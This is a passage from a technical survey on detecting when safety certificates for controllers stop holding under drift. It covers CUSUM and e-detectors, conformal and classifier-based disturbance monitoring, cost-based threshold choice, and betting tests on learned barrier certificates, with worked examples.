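In the earlier example, V climbs by 0.01 a day and passes 0.05 after four days. If it stays at 0.10 from day nine, the accumulated divergence reaches 9.21 nats about 7.7 days after V passes 0.05, compared with 4.5 days for a sudden jump. The system has about 65 violations in those 7.7 days.

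If V instead climbs by only 0.001 a day, the delay is about 31 days, and V has reached 0.081 by then. Over those 31 days, the system has about 48 more violations than it would have had at V = 0.05, compared with about 22 more after a sudden jump.

These figures are for a detector that knows the shape of the drift in advance. It can't be computed with a simple recursion, because new data can make an earlier starting point for the drift the most plausible one. Liang and colleagues therefore search only a recent window, which has to be at least about as long as the expected delay. Their theory also requires the total evidence to grow fast enough. If a disturbance fades so that the evidence per episode falls in proportion to 1/n, the total grows only like ln n, and the guarantee no longer applies.

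An ordinary CUSUM tuned to 0.10 does almost as well for the faster drift, with a delay of about eight days. It does worse for the slower drift, taking about 38 days by the same first-order estimate, because it doesn't climb steadily until V passes 0.072. Chance clusters of violations will often trigger the alarm sooner.

### Drift of unknown size

Using several stakes at once reduces this problem. Ram and Ramdas attain the lower bound with an e-detector that averages Shiryaev–Roberts statistics over a dense set of stakes, so it suits every size of increase. As in the betting test, the statistic for a stake with weight w has to grow by an extra factor of 1/w, which adds at most about ln(1/w)/D to the delay. This added delay doesn't depend on the ARL, so its share of the total delay shrinks as the ARL grows.

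The four equally weighted stakes used earlier, aimed at risks from 0.07 to 0.20, raise the first-order delay at V = 0.10 from 446 to at most 513 episodes. At V = 0.20 they reduce it from 97 to 76, because one of the stakes suits the larger increase in risk. For the slow drift of 0.001 a day, the delay falls from 38 days to about 34. Four stakes are therefore a sensible default unless the operator has good reason to expect a particular increase.

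The alternative is to estimate the new risk from recent data. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) inserts such an estimate into the CUSUM recursion and shows that the law still holds to first order, with a window much shorter than the delay. But this result is for very large ARLs. At V = 0.10, a window of 50 episodes contains about five violations, too few for a stable estimate.

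### Choosing the threshold from costs

The law makes it possible to choose an ARL from costs. A longer ARL reduces the cost of false alarms in proportion, while the cost of delay grows only with the logarithm. Suppose a harmful drift happens once every G episodes on average and raises the risk from ε to V. Adding the two costs and minimising the total gives

ARL = (cost of a stoppage / cost of a violation) × G × D/(V − ε).

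The stoppage after a real drift does not appear, because the operator pays for it whatever the threshold is.

To use the formula, the operator first chooses the smallest increase that matters (a rise to 0.10 in the running example), which fixes the stake and D. The operator then estimates how often such a drift occurs, say once a year, and how many violations would be as bad as one unnecessary stoppage, say five. The formula gives 5 × 36,500 × 0.0207/0.05, or about 75,000 episodes. Simulating at V = 0.05 then gives the threshold, about 970 for CUSUM. A second simulation, with the drift present from the first episode, gives the delay. No other starting time needs simulating because, as Xie, Zou and colleagues note, a change at the beginning is the worst case for both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts.

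| ARL, episodes | CUSUM threshold | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 130 | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| 75,000 | 970 | 2.4 | 15 | 17 |
| 500,000 | 6,500 | 0.4 | 19.5 | 20 |

Losses are measured in units of one violation, and the loss from delay counts only violations above the certified level. An ARL nearly seven times too long adds a loss of about three violations a year, while one 7.5 times too short adds eleven. A longer ARL is therefore the safer choice for an operator who is unsure how large the losses are.

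Quality engineers call this approach economic design. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) names calculating run lengths as one of its main difficulties and uses an approximation by Siegmund. A yes-or-no record is easy enough to simulate that the approximation is unnecessary.

The table assumes the worst case for false alarms, with V exactly at 0.05 before the drift. At V = 0.03, a CUSUM with a threshold of 130 raises a false alarm only about once in 30 years. An operator with good evidence that V is normally below 0.03 can therefore use this lower threshold and save about a day of delay. The guarantee at V = 0.05 is then weaker, with a false alarm every 100 days on average.

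Violation monitoring is the wrong tool when a violation is far more harmful than a stoppage. If one violation is as harmful as a hundred stoppages, the formula gives an ARL of about 150 episodes, or an unnecessary stoppage every day and a half. The approximation is unreliable at such a short ARL, and several violations would still occur before each justified alarm. An operator in this position needs a warning before the first violation.

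## Watching the disturbances instead of the violations

Every run yields a measurement of the disturbance, even when the constraint is never close to being violated, so a change in the environment can show up before violations accumulate. Suppose the controller in the running example violates its constraint whenever a run's average crosswind is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the usual level. If crosswinds follow a normal distribution, V is 0.01. If the mean crosswind then rises by 1.04 standard deviations, V rises to 0.10.

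For this drift, the crosswind provides about 0.54 nats of evidence per run. The violation record provides 0.0207 with a baseline of 0.05, or 0.144 with a baseline of 0.01. At an ARL of 10,000 runs, the delay is approximately 17 runs using the crosswind, compared with 446 and 64 using the violation record. On average, fewer than two violations occur in those 17 runs. But the crosswind alarm is only evidence that the wind has changed, and the operator still has to work out what this means for V.

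### A CUSUM on the mean or the spread

The simplest method applies CUSUM to a summary of each run. Let z be the run's average crosswind, measured in standard deviations above the mean of the 953 scenarios. To detect a rise of one standard deviation, the operator keeps a running total. After each run, the operator resets the total to zero if it is negative, then adds z − 0.5. Successive z values of 1.2, 0.3 and 2.0 bring the total to 0.7, 0.5 and 2.0. The alarm is raised when the total reaches ln 10,000 = 9.21.

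Detecting a change in spread requires a different CUSUM increment. If the standard deviation grows by half, V rises from 0.01 to 0.06, which makes the certificate false even though the mean has not changed. A CUSUM designed for this change adds 0.278z² − 0.405 per run and takes about 42 runs to detect it. A CUSUM designed for a change in the mean is much slower, because its total still tends to fall.

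The operator therefore has to guess which feature of the disturbances will change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a detector designed for one feature is not guaranteed to detect changes that leave that feature the same. The thresholds above also assume a normal distribution. If strong winds are more common than they would be under that distribution, there will be more false alarms than expected.

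### Ranking new disturbances among the scenarios

A conformal test martingale avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution by using only ranks. The operator gives every disturbance a score, such as its average crosswind, and computes for the n-th one

p = (number of earlier scores below it + λ) / n,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. (With ties, λ is multiplied by the number of tied scores, including the new one.) The first run after deployment has n = 954. If its crosswind exceeds that of 900 scenarios, p is about 0.94. As long as the disturbances are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

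A gambler can then bet that p will be large. Multiplying the gambler's wealth by 0.5 + p after each run is a valid bet because this factor averages 1 when p is uniform. In the example, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.22 per run after the drift, so a detector built from this bet takes a little over 40 runs to detect the drift. This is slower than the CUSUM's 17, but its false alarm guarantee holds for every distribution.

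New runs have to be ranked against earlier runs as well as the scenarios. By chance, the 953 scenarios differ slightly from the distribution they came from, and a gambler who ranked new runs only against them could eventually profit from this difference without any drift. But when earlier runs are included, the new conditions gradually become part of the reference, which limits the evidence for a small shift. If the shift is δ standard deviations and comes right after deployment, the evidence never exceeds about 953 × δ²/2 nats, even with the best bet. A shift of 0.1 provides at most 4.8 nats, too little for an alarm at 9.21. A longer period of normal operation before the shift raises this limit.

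The score must not depend on the controller designed from the scenarios. If the score is the margin, for example, every scenario has a positive margin by construction, so new runs rank too low from the first day and the operator needs a fresh reference sample. The runs must also be exchangeable. Storms break this condition, because a stormy day produces 100 high ranks in a row even if the mix of weather is unchanged. As with violations, the operator can fix this by betting once a day, with earlier days as the reference.

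A single martingale that starts at deployment also loses wealth during quiet operation. With the bet above, 100 quiet days reduce its log-wealth by 452 nats, and recovering that loss takes more than 2,000 runs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that this delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period, and in one of their examples it is at least about 9% of that length. Dividing the wealth among several bets does not solve the problem. After the quiet period, almost all the remaining wealth is in the bet that lost least, which may be a bet on a change in the wrong direction.

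An e-detector solves this by starting new bets at every run. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) traces the use of conformal martingales for this problem to 2005, and *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) built CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures on them. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas restart a mixture of bets at each run. In a simulation with a rise of 1.2 standard deviations and a permitted false alarm probability of 5%, the median detection delay for the latest changes was about 350 times shorter than with a single martingale.

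Their theory also shows how much the choice of score matters. Each wind trajectory must be reduced to one number before it can be ranked, and in general only the likelihood ratio between the new and old distributions does this without losing information. The operator doesn't know this ratio in advance but can learn an approximation from the data.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

A classifier two-sample test learns the difference directly. If old and new disturbances have the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart more than half the time on average. Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turned this into a method for data that arrive over time. Each step has three parts:

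1. The classifier guesses whether each of two samples, one old and one new, is old or new.
2. The monitor computes a confidence interval for the classifier's accuracy over a recent window, and raises an alarm if the interval excludes one half.
3. The classifier trains on the two samples.

The classifier guesses each sample's label before training on it, so every sample can be used for both testing and training. In the running example, a one-day window contains 200 guesses. At a significance level of 1%, the monitor raises an alarm if at least 119 or at most 81 of them are correct. After the crosswind drift, the best possible classifier would get about 70% right, or about 140.

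Jang and colleagues tested the method on photographs of dogs, with 60 breeds as the old data and 60 others as the new. After a sudden change, it needed 190 new images to reach a detection rate of 80%. A version that set aside every second sample for testing needed 720, and a conformal martingale needed 660. A method based on a learned similarity measure needed only 180, but its false positive rate in this scenario was 2.5%, above the permitted 1%. When the change was gradual, the new method needed 620 images and the similarity method needed 790, while the others did not reach 80%. The conformal martingale used a fixed betting function and predates the restarted version, so its result is only weak evidence of how current conformal methods would perform.

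The 1% limit applies to each check separately. Jang and colleagues chose this because, they argue, a bound over the whole run would rule out a guarantee of detecting late changes. However, with restarts and a shrinking error budget, such a bound only makes the detection delay grow slowly. An operator could use such restarts here too, by betting that each guess is correct.

Reusing scenarios causes a more practical problem. At one scenario per run, the 953 scenarios last less than ten days. After that, the classifier can recognise scenarios it has already trained on, and its accuracy rises above one half even without drift. An engineer with a simulator can avoid this by drawing new scenarios.

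### What a change in the disturbances implies for V

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, as *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) defines it. A violation is one such event, so

V after drift ≤ V before drift + total variation distance.

If the distance is 0.03, a certificate that the violation probability is at most 0.05 still guarantees that it is at most 0.08, with the same confidence 1 − β. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a result of the same form, in which a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − α still holds with probability at least 1 − α − ρ if the distance is at most ρ.

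In the running example, the engineer sampled 953 scenarios when 643 would have been enough. At the same β, the full sample supports a limit of about 0.034, so the original certificate for 0.05 still holds after any drift with a distance of up to about 0.016.

The bound is often far too pessimistic, because the distance covers all events and V concerns only one. The next table gives three examples. In the second, the headwind rises by three standard deviations, but the constraint depends only on the crosswind. In the third, violating gusts become twice as common, while the relative frequencies of the other disturbances stay the same. The last column applies the delay law to a detector that knows both distributions and has an ARL of 10,000 runs.

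| Drift | Distance | V before | V after | Largest V the bound allows | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean crosswind rises | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 17 runs |
| Mean headwind rises | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 2 runs |
| Violating gusts double | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 760 runs |

The harmless headwind drift triggers the fastest alarm. The gusts make the certificate false, yet they move the mean crosswind by only 0.07 standard deviations, and no classifier could detect them with more than 51.5% accuracy. Measuring the full disturbance doesn't help detect the gusts, because only the frequency of violations has changed, and the violation record already contains all the evidence of that change.

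### Why the distance is hard to measure

An operator who could measure the distance could update the certificate directly, but measuring it is rarely practical in high dimension. For continuous disturbances, the 953 scenarios and the new runs share no points, so the distance between the two samples is always 1, even if they come from the same distribution. Dividing the disturbances into coarse cells doesn't help much. Ten features with three levels each give 59,049 cells, and the scenarios leave at least 98% of them empty.

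A classifier gives a lower bound on the distance. The best possible accuracy is (1 + distance)/2, so an accuracy of 0.60 implies a distance of at least 0.20, apart from sampling error. But poor accuracy does not imply a small distance, since another classifier might be more accurate. Even the best classifier would need about 10,000 runs, or more than three months, to detect a distance of 0.03.

Measuring the shift in a single number is much easier. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) compares only the distributions of a robot's cost in simulation and in reality, using the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap in one direction between their cumulative probabilities. About 2,600 runs are enough to estimate this distance to within 0.03 with 99% confidence. Even this measure can be pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, it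 was positive although the shift made the guarantee more reliable. For a certificate, the operator would need to compute the cost of each run, for instance by replaying the disturbance, and could then check directly whether the run violated the constraint.

### Scenario designs with a drift allowance

Some scenario designs allow for a stated amount of drift from the start. They measure it by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the disturbances to turn the old distribution into the new one. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, proved that if this distance is at most μ, then with confidence 1 − β

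V after drift ≤ ε(R) + μ/R.

R is a radius the engineer chooses, and ε(R) bounds the probability that a disturbance from the old distribution lies within R of a violating disturbance. The engineer computes ε(R) by counting the scenarios that lie within R of a violating disturbance or whose removal would change the design.

The proof pairs each new disturbance with an old one so that the average distance within pairs is at most μ, or as close to μ as we like. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction μ/R of the pairs are more than R apart. In any other pair, if the new disturbance causes a violation, the old one lies within R of a violating disturbance, and the probability of that is at most ε(R).

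A larger R reduces μ/R but increases ε(R), so the engineer tries several values and divides β among them. Campi and colleagues illustrate this with 500 random points in a disk of radius 1. The design is the smallest convex region containing all the points, and a new point outside it is a violation. With μ = 0.001, the best of 30 radii was 0.023 and gave a risk bound of 0.209. They constructed two harmful drifts of size μ, which produced actual risks of 0.072 and 0.118. With 2,000 points and μ = 0.0001, the bound was 0.066 and the actual risks were 0.026 and 0.037.

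An engineer can calculate such an allowance for an ordinary scenario design, because the design does not need to be robust. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) apply the theorem to sets that should contain a system's whole future trajectory. They shifted the means of the initial state and the disturbance slightly and increased their standard deviations by 5%, which corresponds to μ of at most 0.0243. For all three set shapes they tried, the share of 3,000 new trajectories that left the set stayed below the bound. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues, 2025) extends the same kind of allowance to storage services from parked electric cars.

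The allowance can be very small. Suppose R is 1 m/s and ε(R) is 0.04. A certificate for 0.05 then leaves 0.01 for μ/R, so the disturbances may move by only 0.01 m/s on average. If every wind speed rose by 0.5 m/s, the formula would give a useless bound of 0.54. But no disturbance would move by more than R, so the same proof without Markov's inequality gives V ≤ 0.04. Knowing the largest movement can therefore be far more useful than knowing the average.

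The engineer also has to know μ in advance, and estimating it from data runs into the same problem of dimension. In d dimensions, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest of n old ones shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many scenarios. A simple statistic such as the mean wind speed can still show that the drift has exceeded μ. If the distance between two wind trajectories is their largest difference at any time step, drift within μ can change the mean by at most μ, so a larger change proves that the allowance has been exceeded. However, the drift can also exceed μ without changing the mean that much.

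### Predicting violations from unlabelled runs

The operator can learn more about V from disturbances by using them to predict violations. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* for machine-learning models whose true outcomes are unavailable after deployment. They trained a second model to estimate the first model's error from its input, then used labelled data to choose a threshold above which an estimate counts as a warning. They looked for thresholds that caught as many large errors as possible while keeping false warnings below 20% of all warnings.

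The second model does not have to be accurate. Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, and simulated drift by removing most of one subgroup from the training data and gradually bringing it back. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the warnings still caught 40% to 90% of the large errors. The share of false warnings almost always stayed below 25%, although it sometimes reached 40%.

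Applied to a certificate, the method gives a lower bound on V:

share of runs with a warning − share of runs with a false warning before deployment − allowances for sampling error.

This bound is valid only if false warnings do not become more common after deployment. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and the predictor catches 70% of violations. When V rises to 0.10, the bound approaches 0.07, which is enough for an alarm. At V = 0.06 it approaches only 0.042, so the method never detects that the certificate is false. It can detect only values of V above 0.05/0.70, or about 0.071. With a predictor that catches 40% of violations, the method would miss even the rise to 0.10.

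Drift can also make the predictor wrong. If ice starts to form on the aircraft and the predictor uses only wind data, warnings stay rare while violations increase. A new wind pattern that looks dangerous but is harmless can cause a false alarm. The operator cannot detect either error without observing some true outcomes.

A small number of audited runs solves this problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* estimates the risk at each step as

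η × (average prediction on unlabelled data) + average of (true outcome − η × prediction) on labelled data.

The second term corrects the predictor's bias, so the estimate is right on average no matter how poor the predictor is. The weight η, which the monitor sets from past data, determines how much the estimate relies on predictions. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not invalidate the false alarm guarantee.

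In the experiments, each step had one labelled and 15 unlabelled samples, and the permitted false alarm probability was 0.25. As noise in a stream of images increased, the average risk passed its limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the labels. A monitor without labels raised no alarm. For a language model that started to receive harder questions, the risk passed its limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about 530. The predictions shortened the delay by about 20% for the images and 12% for the language model. Better predictors shortened it further, and with the strongest one the language model alarm came at about step 450.

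At 15 unlabelled runs per labelled one, the operator audits about six of the controller's runs a day. If the predictor catches 70% of violations and 20% of its warnings are false, the predictions roughly halve the variance of the estimate at V = 0.10, so six audits give about the same precision as twelve without predictions. Whenever the operator can do a few audits, combining them with predictions is a better use of disturbance data than monitoring without labels.

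### Combining the two alarms

A violation alarm is evidence against the certificate, so the operator should treat the certificate as invalid. If only the disturbance alarm has fired, the operator should treat the certificate as unconfirmed and start checking V more closely.

Suppose the operator wants the two detectors together to have the same false alarm guarantee as one detector with a threshold of 36,500. A detector with a share w of the false alarm budget needs a threshold of 36,500/w, which adds ln(1/w)/D to its delay. The total added delay is smallest when the shares are proportional to 1/D, so the slower detector should get more. With D at 0.0207 nats per run for violations and 0.22 for the ranks, the shares are about 91% and 9%.

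| Split, violations/disturbances | Thresholds | Added delay, violations | Added delay, disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 73,000 and 73,000 | 33 runs | 3 runs |
| 90/10 | 40,600 and 365,000 | 5 runs | 11 runs |

When nothing has changed and the certificate is true, the probability of any false alarm within t runs is at most t/40,600 + t/365,000, or about t/36,500. For the first 30 days this is 8.2%, the same as for a single detector. This bound holds however the two detectors depend on each other, but by itself it guarantees a combined ARL of only about half a year. An operator who can investigate disturbance alarms with little effort can give them a separate, larger false-alarm budget.

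A disturbance alarm can also speed up the test of V by providing a starting time. After the alarm, the operator starts a new betting test on violations, with a wealth of 1 and α = 0.01, and keeps the main violation detector running. In the crosswind example, the disturbance alarm comes after about 60 runs and the new test takes about 223 more, for a total of about 280. The same approximation gives about 510 runs for the main detector with its threshold of 40,600. Each new test has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm while V stays at or below 0.05, so five harmless drifts a year would add about one false alarm every 20 years.

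A disturbance alarm is most likely to come during a storm. Where violations cluster, the new test should therefore start on a day whose weather does not depend on the storm that caused the alarm, and it should again bet once a day.

If neither the new test nor the audits show an excess of violations, the operator can restart the disturbance detector with recent runs as its reference. Without the restart, the detector would keep raising alarms about the same harmless change. But over repeated restarts, a series of drifts, each too small to cause concern, could raise V above 0.05. The violation detector should therefore keep its baseline of 0.05 however often the disturbance reference changes.

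## Checking a learned barrier certificate at every step

Violations measure V directly but are rare, and the operator can learn little about V from disturbance data, which arrive quickly. The barrier function described earlier, also called a barrier certificate, can give the operator a signal that is both frequent and tied to safety. If each run in our example has 200 steps, checking the function at every step gives 20,000 observations a day instead of 100.

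### How a barrier bounds the risk

Let B(x) be the barrier's value at state x. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is at most its current value.

The probability that a system starting at x₀ ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most B(x₀). This is Ville's inequality again, with B/B(x₀) as the gambler's wealth. A process that satisfies the third condition is called a supermartingale. Other supermartingale certificates prove different properties, such as that a system will eventually reach a target.

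Cao and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. The next state is (0.5 + 1.5ξ) · x(1 − x²), where ξ is random and uniform between −1 and 1, and the safe states lie between −1 and 1. The barrier is B(x) = x². The square of the first factor averages 1, so the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². At x = 0.4, B is 0.16 and its expected next value is 0.113, and the probability of ever leaving the safe set from there is at most 0.16.

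In the running example, a barrier with B(x₀) ≤ 0.05 at every starting state would guarantee that V is at most 0.05. The state would have to include the output energy used so far, because the certificate also limits the total energy of a run.

### What a scenario program can certify

Engineers usually choose B from a family of functions with adjustable coefficients, which a scenario program can set. The scope of the resulting guarantee depends on whether the engineer samples disturbances, whole trajectories or states.

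In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sample disturbances and assume that the dynamics are known. One of their methods looks for a function h that is positive only at safe states and keeps at least a fixed fraction of its value after every sampled disturbance. As long as this rule holds, a system that starts where h is positive stays there. The scenario theorem limits the probability that a new disturbance breaks the rule.

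To keep the risk over 200 independent steps below 0.05, the risk per step can be at most 0.000256. With ten coefficients and β = 10⁻⁶, the simple condition requires about 186,000 sampled disturbances, or 929 runs, which is close to the 953 scenarios in the running example. The barrier therefore needs no more data than the original certificate, but it needs disturbances that are independent from one step to the next, and a gust lasting several steps violates this assumption.

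A condition on the expected value of B is harder to certify, because an average cannot be checked from a single disturbance. The engineer has to estimate the average from samples and then bound the error for every barrier in the family, since the choice of barrier depends on the same samples. Wu and colleagues point out that several earlier papers used a bound that is valid for one fixed barrier, and that applying it to a barrier chosen from the data needs further justification. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends the approach from a finite to an unlimited number of steps.

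Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, sample whole trajectories and train a neural network as the certificate. In a run of T steps, the certificate's value may rise at each step by less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on starting states and its lowest value on unsafe states, so the total rise is too small for the trajectory to reach an unsafe state. With confidence 1 − β, a new trajectory breaks the certificate's conditions with probability at most ε. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) gives the same kind of guarantee for continuous time.

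This version is the easiest to monitor with the methods already described. The operator checks whether the barrier's value rose too much at any step of each run, records a yes or no, and applies the betting test for violations with the same ε. Because the record also counts runs that broke the condition but stayed safe, the operator can detect a problem before unsafe runs become frequent.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) sample states. They first train a neural network, then use a scenario program to set the weights of its last layer. The program is linear because it sets only those weights. The number of samples follows the same formula as in the running example. For a ten-dimensional system, a million samples took about 94 seconds to process. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions then hold at all but 0.013% of states.

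That percentage applies to the distribution the engineer sampled from, and the system may visit the exceptional states far more often. For example, every run may pass through a narrow region where the condition fails. Kong and colleagues therefore claim safety only if the conditions also hold at the exceptional states. The samples also contain no information about the disturbances, which the program represents with a noise model. If the noise changes, the certificate can fail even at states the program checked.

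A monitor that tests the barrier condition at every step can correctly raise an alarm on the first day, even without drift, if the system often visits states where the condition never held.

### Betting on the barrier's increments

The monitor that Cao and colleagues published in October 2026 applies the betting test to the change in B. Let δ be B after the next step minus B now. If the barrier condition holds, δ has an expected value of at most zero given the past. After each step, the monitor multiplies its wealth by

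1 + λδ,

where it chooses the stake λ ≥ 0 before the step. The expected value of this factor is at most 1, so the wealth is an e-process as long as it cannot become negative. B can fall by at most its current value, because it never goes below zero. A stake of at most 1/B(x) therefore keeps the factor non-negative. The monitor needs only the states and the barrier, and no model of the dynamics or the disturbances.

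Always choosing the largest stake, λ = 1/B(x), makes the wealth equal to B(xₜ)/B(x₀). The monitor then raises an alarm when the barrier's value has grown by a factor of 1/α. This direct monitor is valid, but it loses wealth whenever B falls.

The adaptive monitor bets only when B has recently been rising. It keeps a sum S of past increments and a sum Q of their squares, and reduces the weight of older terms by 8% at each step. The stake is zero if S is negative, and otherwise S/Q, capped at 1/B(x) and at 100.

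Without the reduction in weight, S would equal B(xₜ) − B(x₀), and an early fall could hide a later rise. Suppose B falls steadily for 100 steps and then rises at the same rate. The unweighted sum would not become positive until the 101st step of the rise, whereas the weighted sum becomes positive at the ninth.

The cap also prevents the wealth from growing by a larger factor than B does during a rise, whatever the stakes. If B climbs steadily from 0.10 to 1, the wealth grows at most tenfold, which is not enough for an alarm at α = 0.05. The monitor works best when B starts very low or repeatedly rises and falls, because the adaptive stakes can increase the wealth during each rise without losing much of it during each fall.

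### A threshold that changes during the episode

Cao and colleagues also let the alarm threshold vary over an episode of K steps. The monitor raises an alarm at step t if its wealth is at least

a^(K−t)/α.

With a = 1, the threshold stays at 1/α. With a > 1, it starts higher and falls to 1/α at the end, which suits a system that often fluctuates harmlessly just after it starts. With a < 1, it starts lower and rises to 1/α, so early alarms need less evidence.

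To bound the false alarms, let pₛ be the probability that the first alarm comes at step s while the barrier condition holds. The wealth at that moment is at least a^(K−s)/α, and the expected wealth when the monitor stops is at most 1. Therefore

Σ a^(K−s) pₛ ≤ α, with the sum running over s = 1, …, K.

If a ≥ 1, every coefficient is at least 1, so the probability of a false alarm during the episode is at most α. The probability of a false alarm by step t is at most α/a^(K−t), which is much smaller early in the episode. If a < 1, the smallest coefficient is a^(K−1), and the bound for the whole episode rises to α/a^(K−1).

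In most of the experiments, K is 400 and α is 0.05. A patient threshold that starts at about 1,090 and falls to 20 keeps the bound at 5%. An impatient one that starts at about 7.4 and rises to 20 increases the bound to 13.6%. Cao and colleagues show that no threshold below 1/α can keep the 5% guarantee for every possible wealth process. A patient threshold never raises an alarm earlier than a constant one, so it makes sense only if an early false alarm is worse than a late one.

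All these bounds apply to a single episode, because the wealth resets to 1 at the start of each episode. At 100 episodes a day, α = 0.05 would permit five false alarms a day. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error among the episodes, which makes each test less sensitive.

The operator can instead carry evidence from one episode to the next, so that weak evidence from many short episodes can add up to an alarm. If the barrier condition holds, an episode's final wealth has an expected value of at most 1, so this wealth can replace the violation factor in a Shiryaev–Roberts detector. A threshold of 36,500 again guarantees an ARL of at least one year.

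### Simulated systems and a robot arm

Cao and colleagues tested the monitors from 1,000 starting states per system, with 1,000 runs from each. The first system is the one-dimensional example with B(x) = x². The second is a two-dimensional oscillator with a valid barrier. They also tested the oscillator with extra noise that began at step 100 and always pushed in the same direction. The third system has a neural controller and a neural barrier that was invalid from the start. These are the results with the constant threshold and α = 5%.

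| System | Highest alarm rate from any start, direct | Highest alarm rate from any start, adaptive | Starts with an alarm rate above 5%, direct | Starts with an alarm rate above 5%, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional, valid | 4.8% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator, valid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oscillator, noise from step 100 | 100% | 92.0% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
| Neural barrier, invalid | 69.4% | 96.3% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

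The direct monitor detected the extra noise in every run from some starting states, but rarely from most others. It works well where B(x₀) is tiny, because a small absolute rise then triggers an alarm. The adaptive monitor was effective from a much wider range of starting states. The patient threshold reduced its shares in the last column only slightly, to 79.9% and 78.4%.

Mixtures of fixed stakes did poorly, with alarm rates above 5% for at most 22.4% of starts. Fixed stakes keep losing wealth while B falls, as the oscillator's barrier often did before the noise began. The adaptive monitor's performance depends on its settings. Without the reduced weight for old increments, it raised far fewer alarms for both invalid barriers. On the oscillator, a maximum stake below 100 was too small. An operator cannot tune these settings on a drift that has not happened yet, so dividing the wealth among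 several adaptive rules would be sensible.

The evidence against the neural barrier took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and 100-step episodes produced no alarms. With 200-step episodes, a monitor that resets at the start of each one could miss a similar fault in most of them. This is a strong reason to carry evidence across episodes.

The most practical test used a simulated robot arm controlled by a neural network that acts on written instructions and camera images. The arm performed three household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Cao and colleagues trained one barrier per task on 20 runs without faults. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around the workspace. They then introduced six faults that either rotated the arm's commands or pushed its hand with a constant force. The monitor used an impatient threshold and α = 0.1, and an alarm locked the arm's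 brakes.

The arm left the box in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the stop and in 19 with it. The choice of threshold had a large effect. A constant threshold left 40 unsafe runs, and a patient one left 65. In one run with reversed commands, the alarm came at step 154, and the arm would have left the box at step 206 without the stop, which is a warning of 2.6 seconds at 20 steps a second.

The arm sometimes left the box too quickly for the monitor to catch. This happened most often when a strong force pushed the hand during the drawer task and when large rotations affected the bowl task. In these runs the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, or less than two seconds. A limit on speed or distance from the edge would protect against such failures better than a test that must first collect evidence.

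At least 54 of the monitor's 137 alarms stopped runs that would have stayed inside the box. These runs all had faults, so the alarms were not false in the statistical sense, but each one interrupted the task. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults. This is encouraging, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 10%, and the theoretical bound for this threshold is 27%.

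### Certificates that fail only in some places

Giacobbe and colleagues, also in October 2026, designed a monitor for one long trajectory without restarts. It covers certificates whose expected value has to fall by a set amount as well as those whose expected value only must not rise. After each step, the monitor calculates a score:

score = (change in the certificate − allowed change) / (largest possible fall).

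The largest possible fall is also measured relative to the allowed change, so the score is never below −1. The score's expected value is at most zero while the certificate's condition holds. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × score, where the stake λ is between 0 and 1.

Their example is a robot that climbs towards a target in steps of 0.01 and sometimes slips back by the same distance. The certificate is the distance to the target, which must fall by 0.005 per step on average. A forward step beats this requirement by 0.005, and a slip misses it by 0.015. Dividing the shortfall by 0.02 gives a score of −0.25 for a forward step and 0.75 for a slip. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the average score is zero. On a slope where it slips half the time, the average is 0.25.

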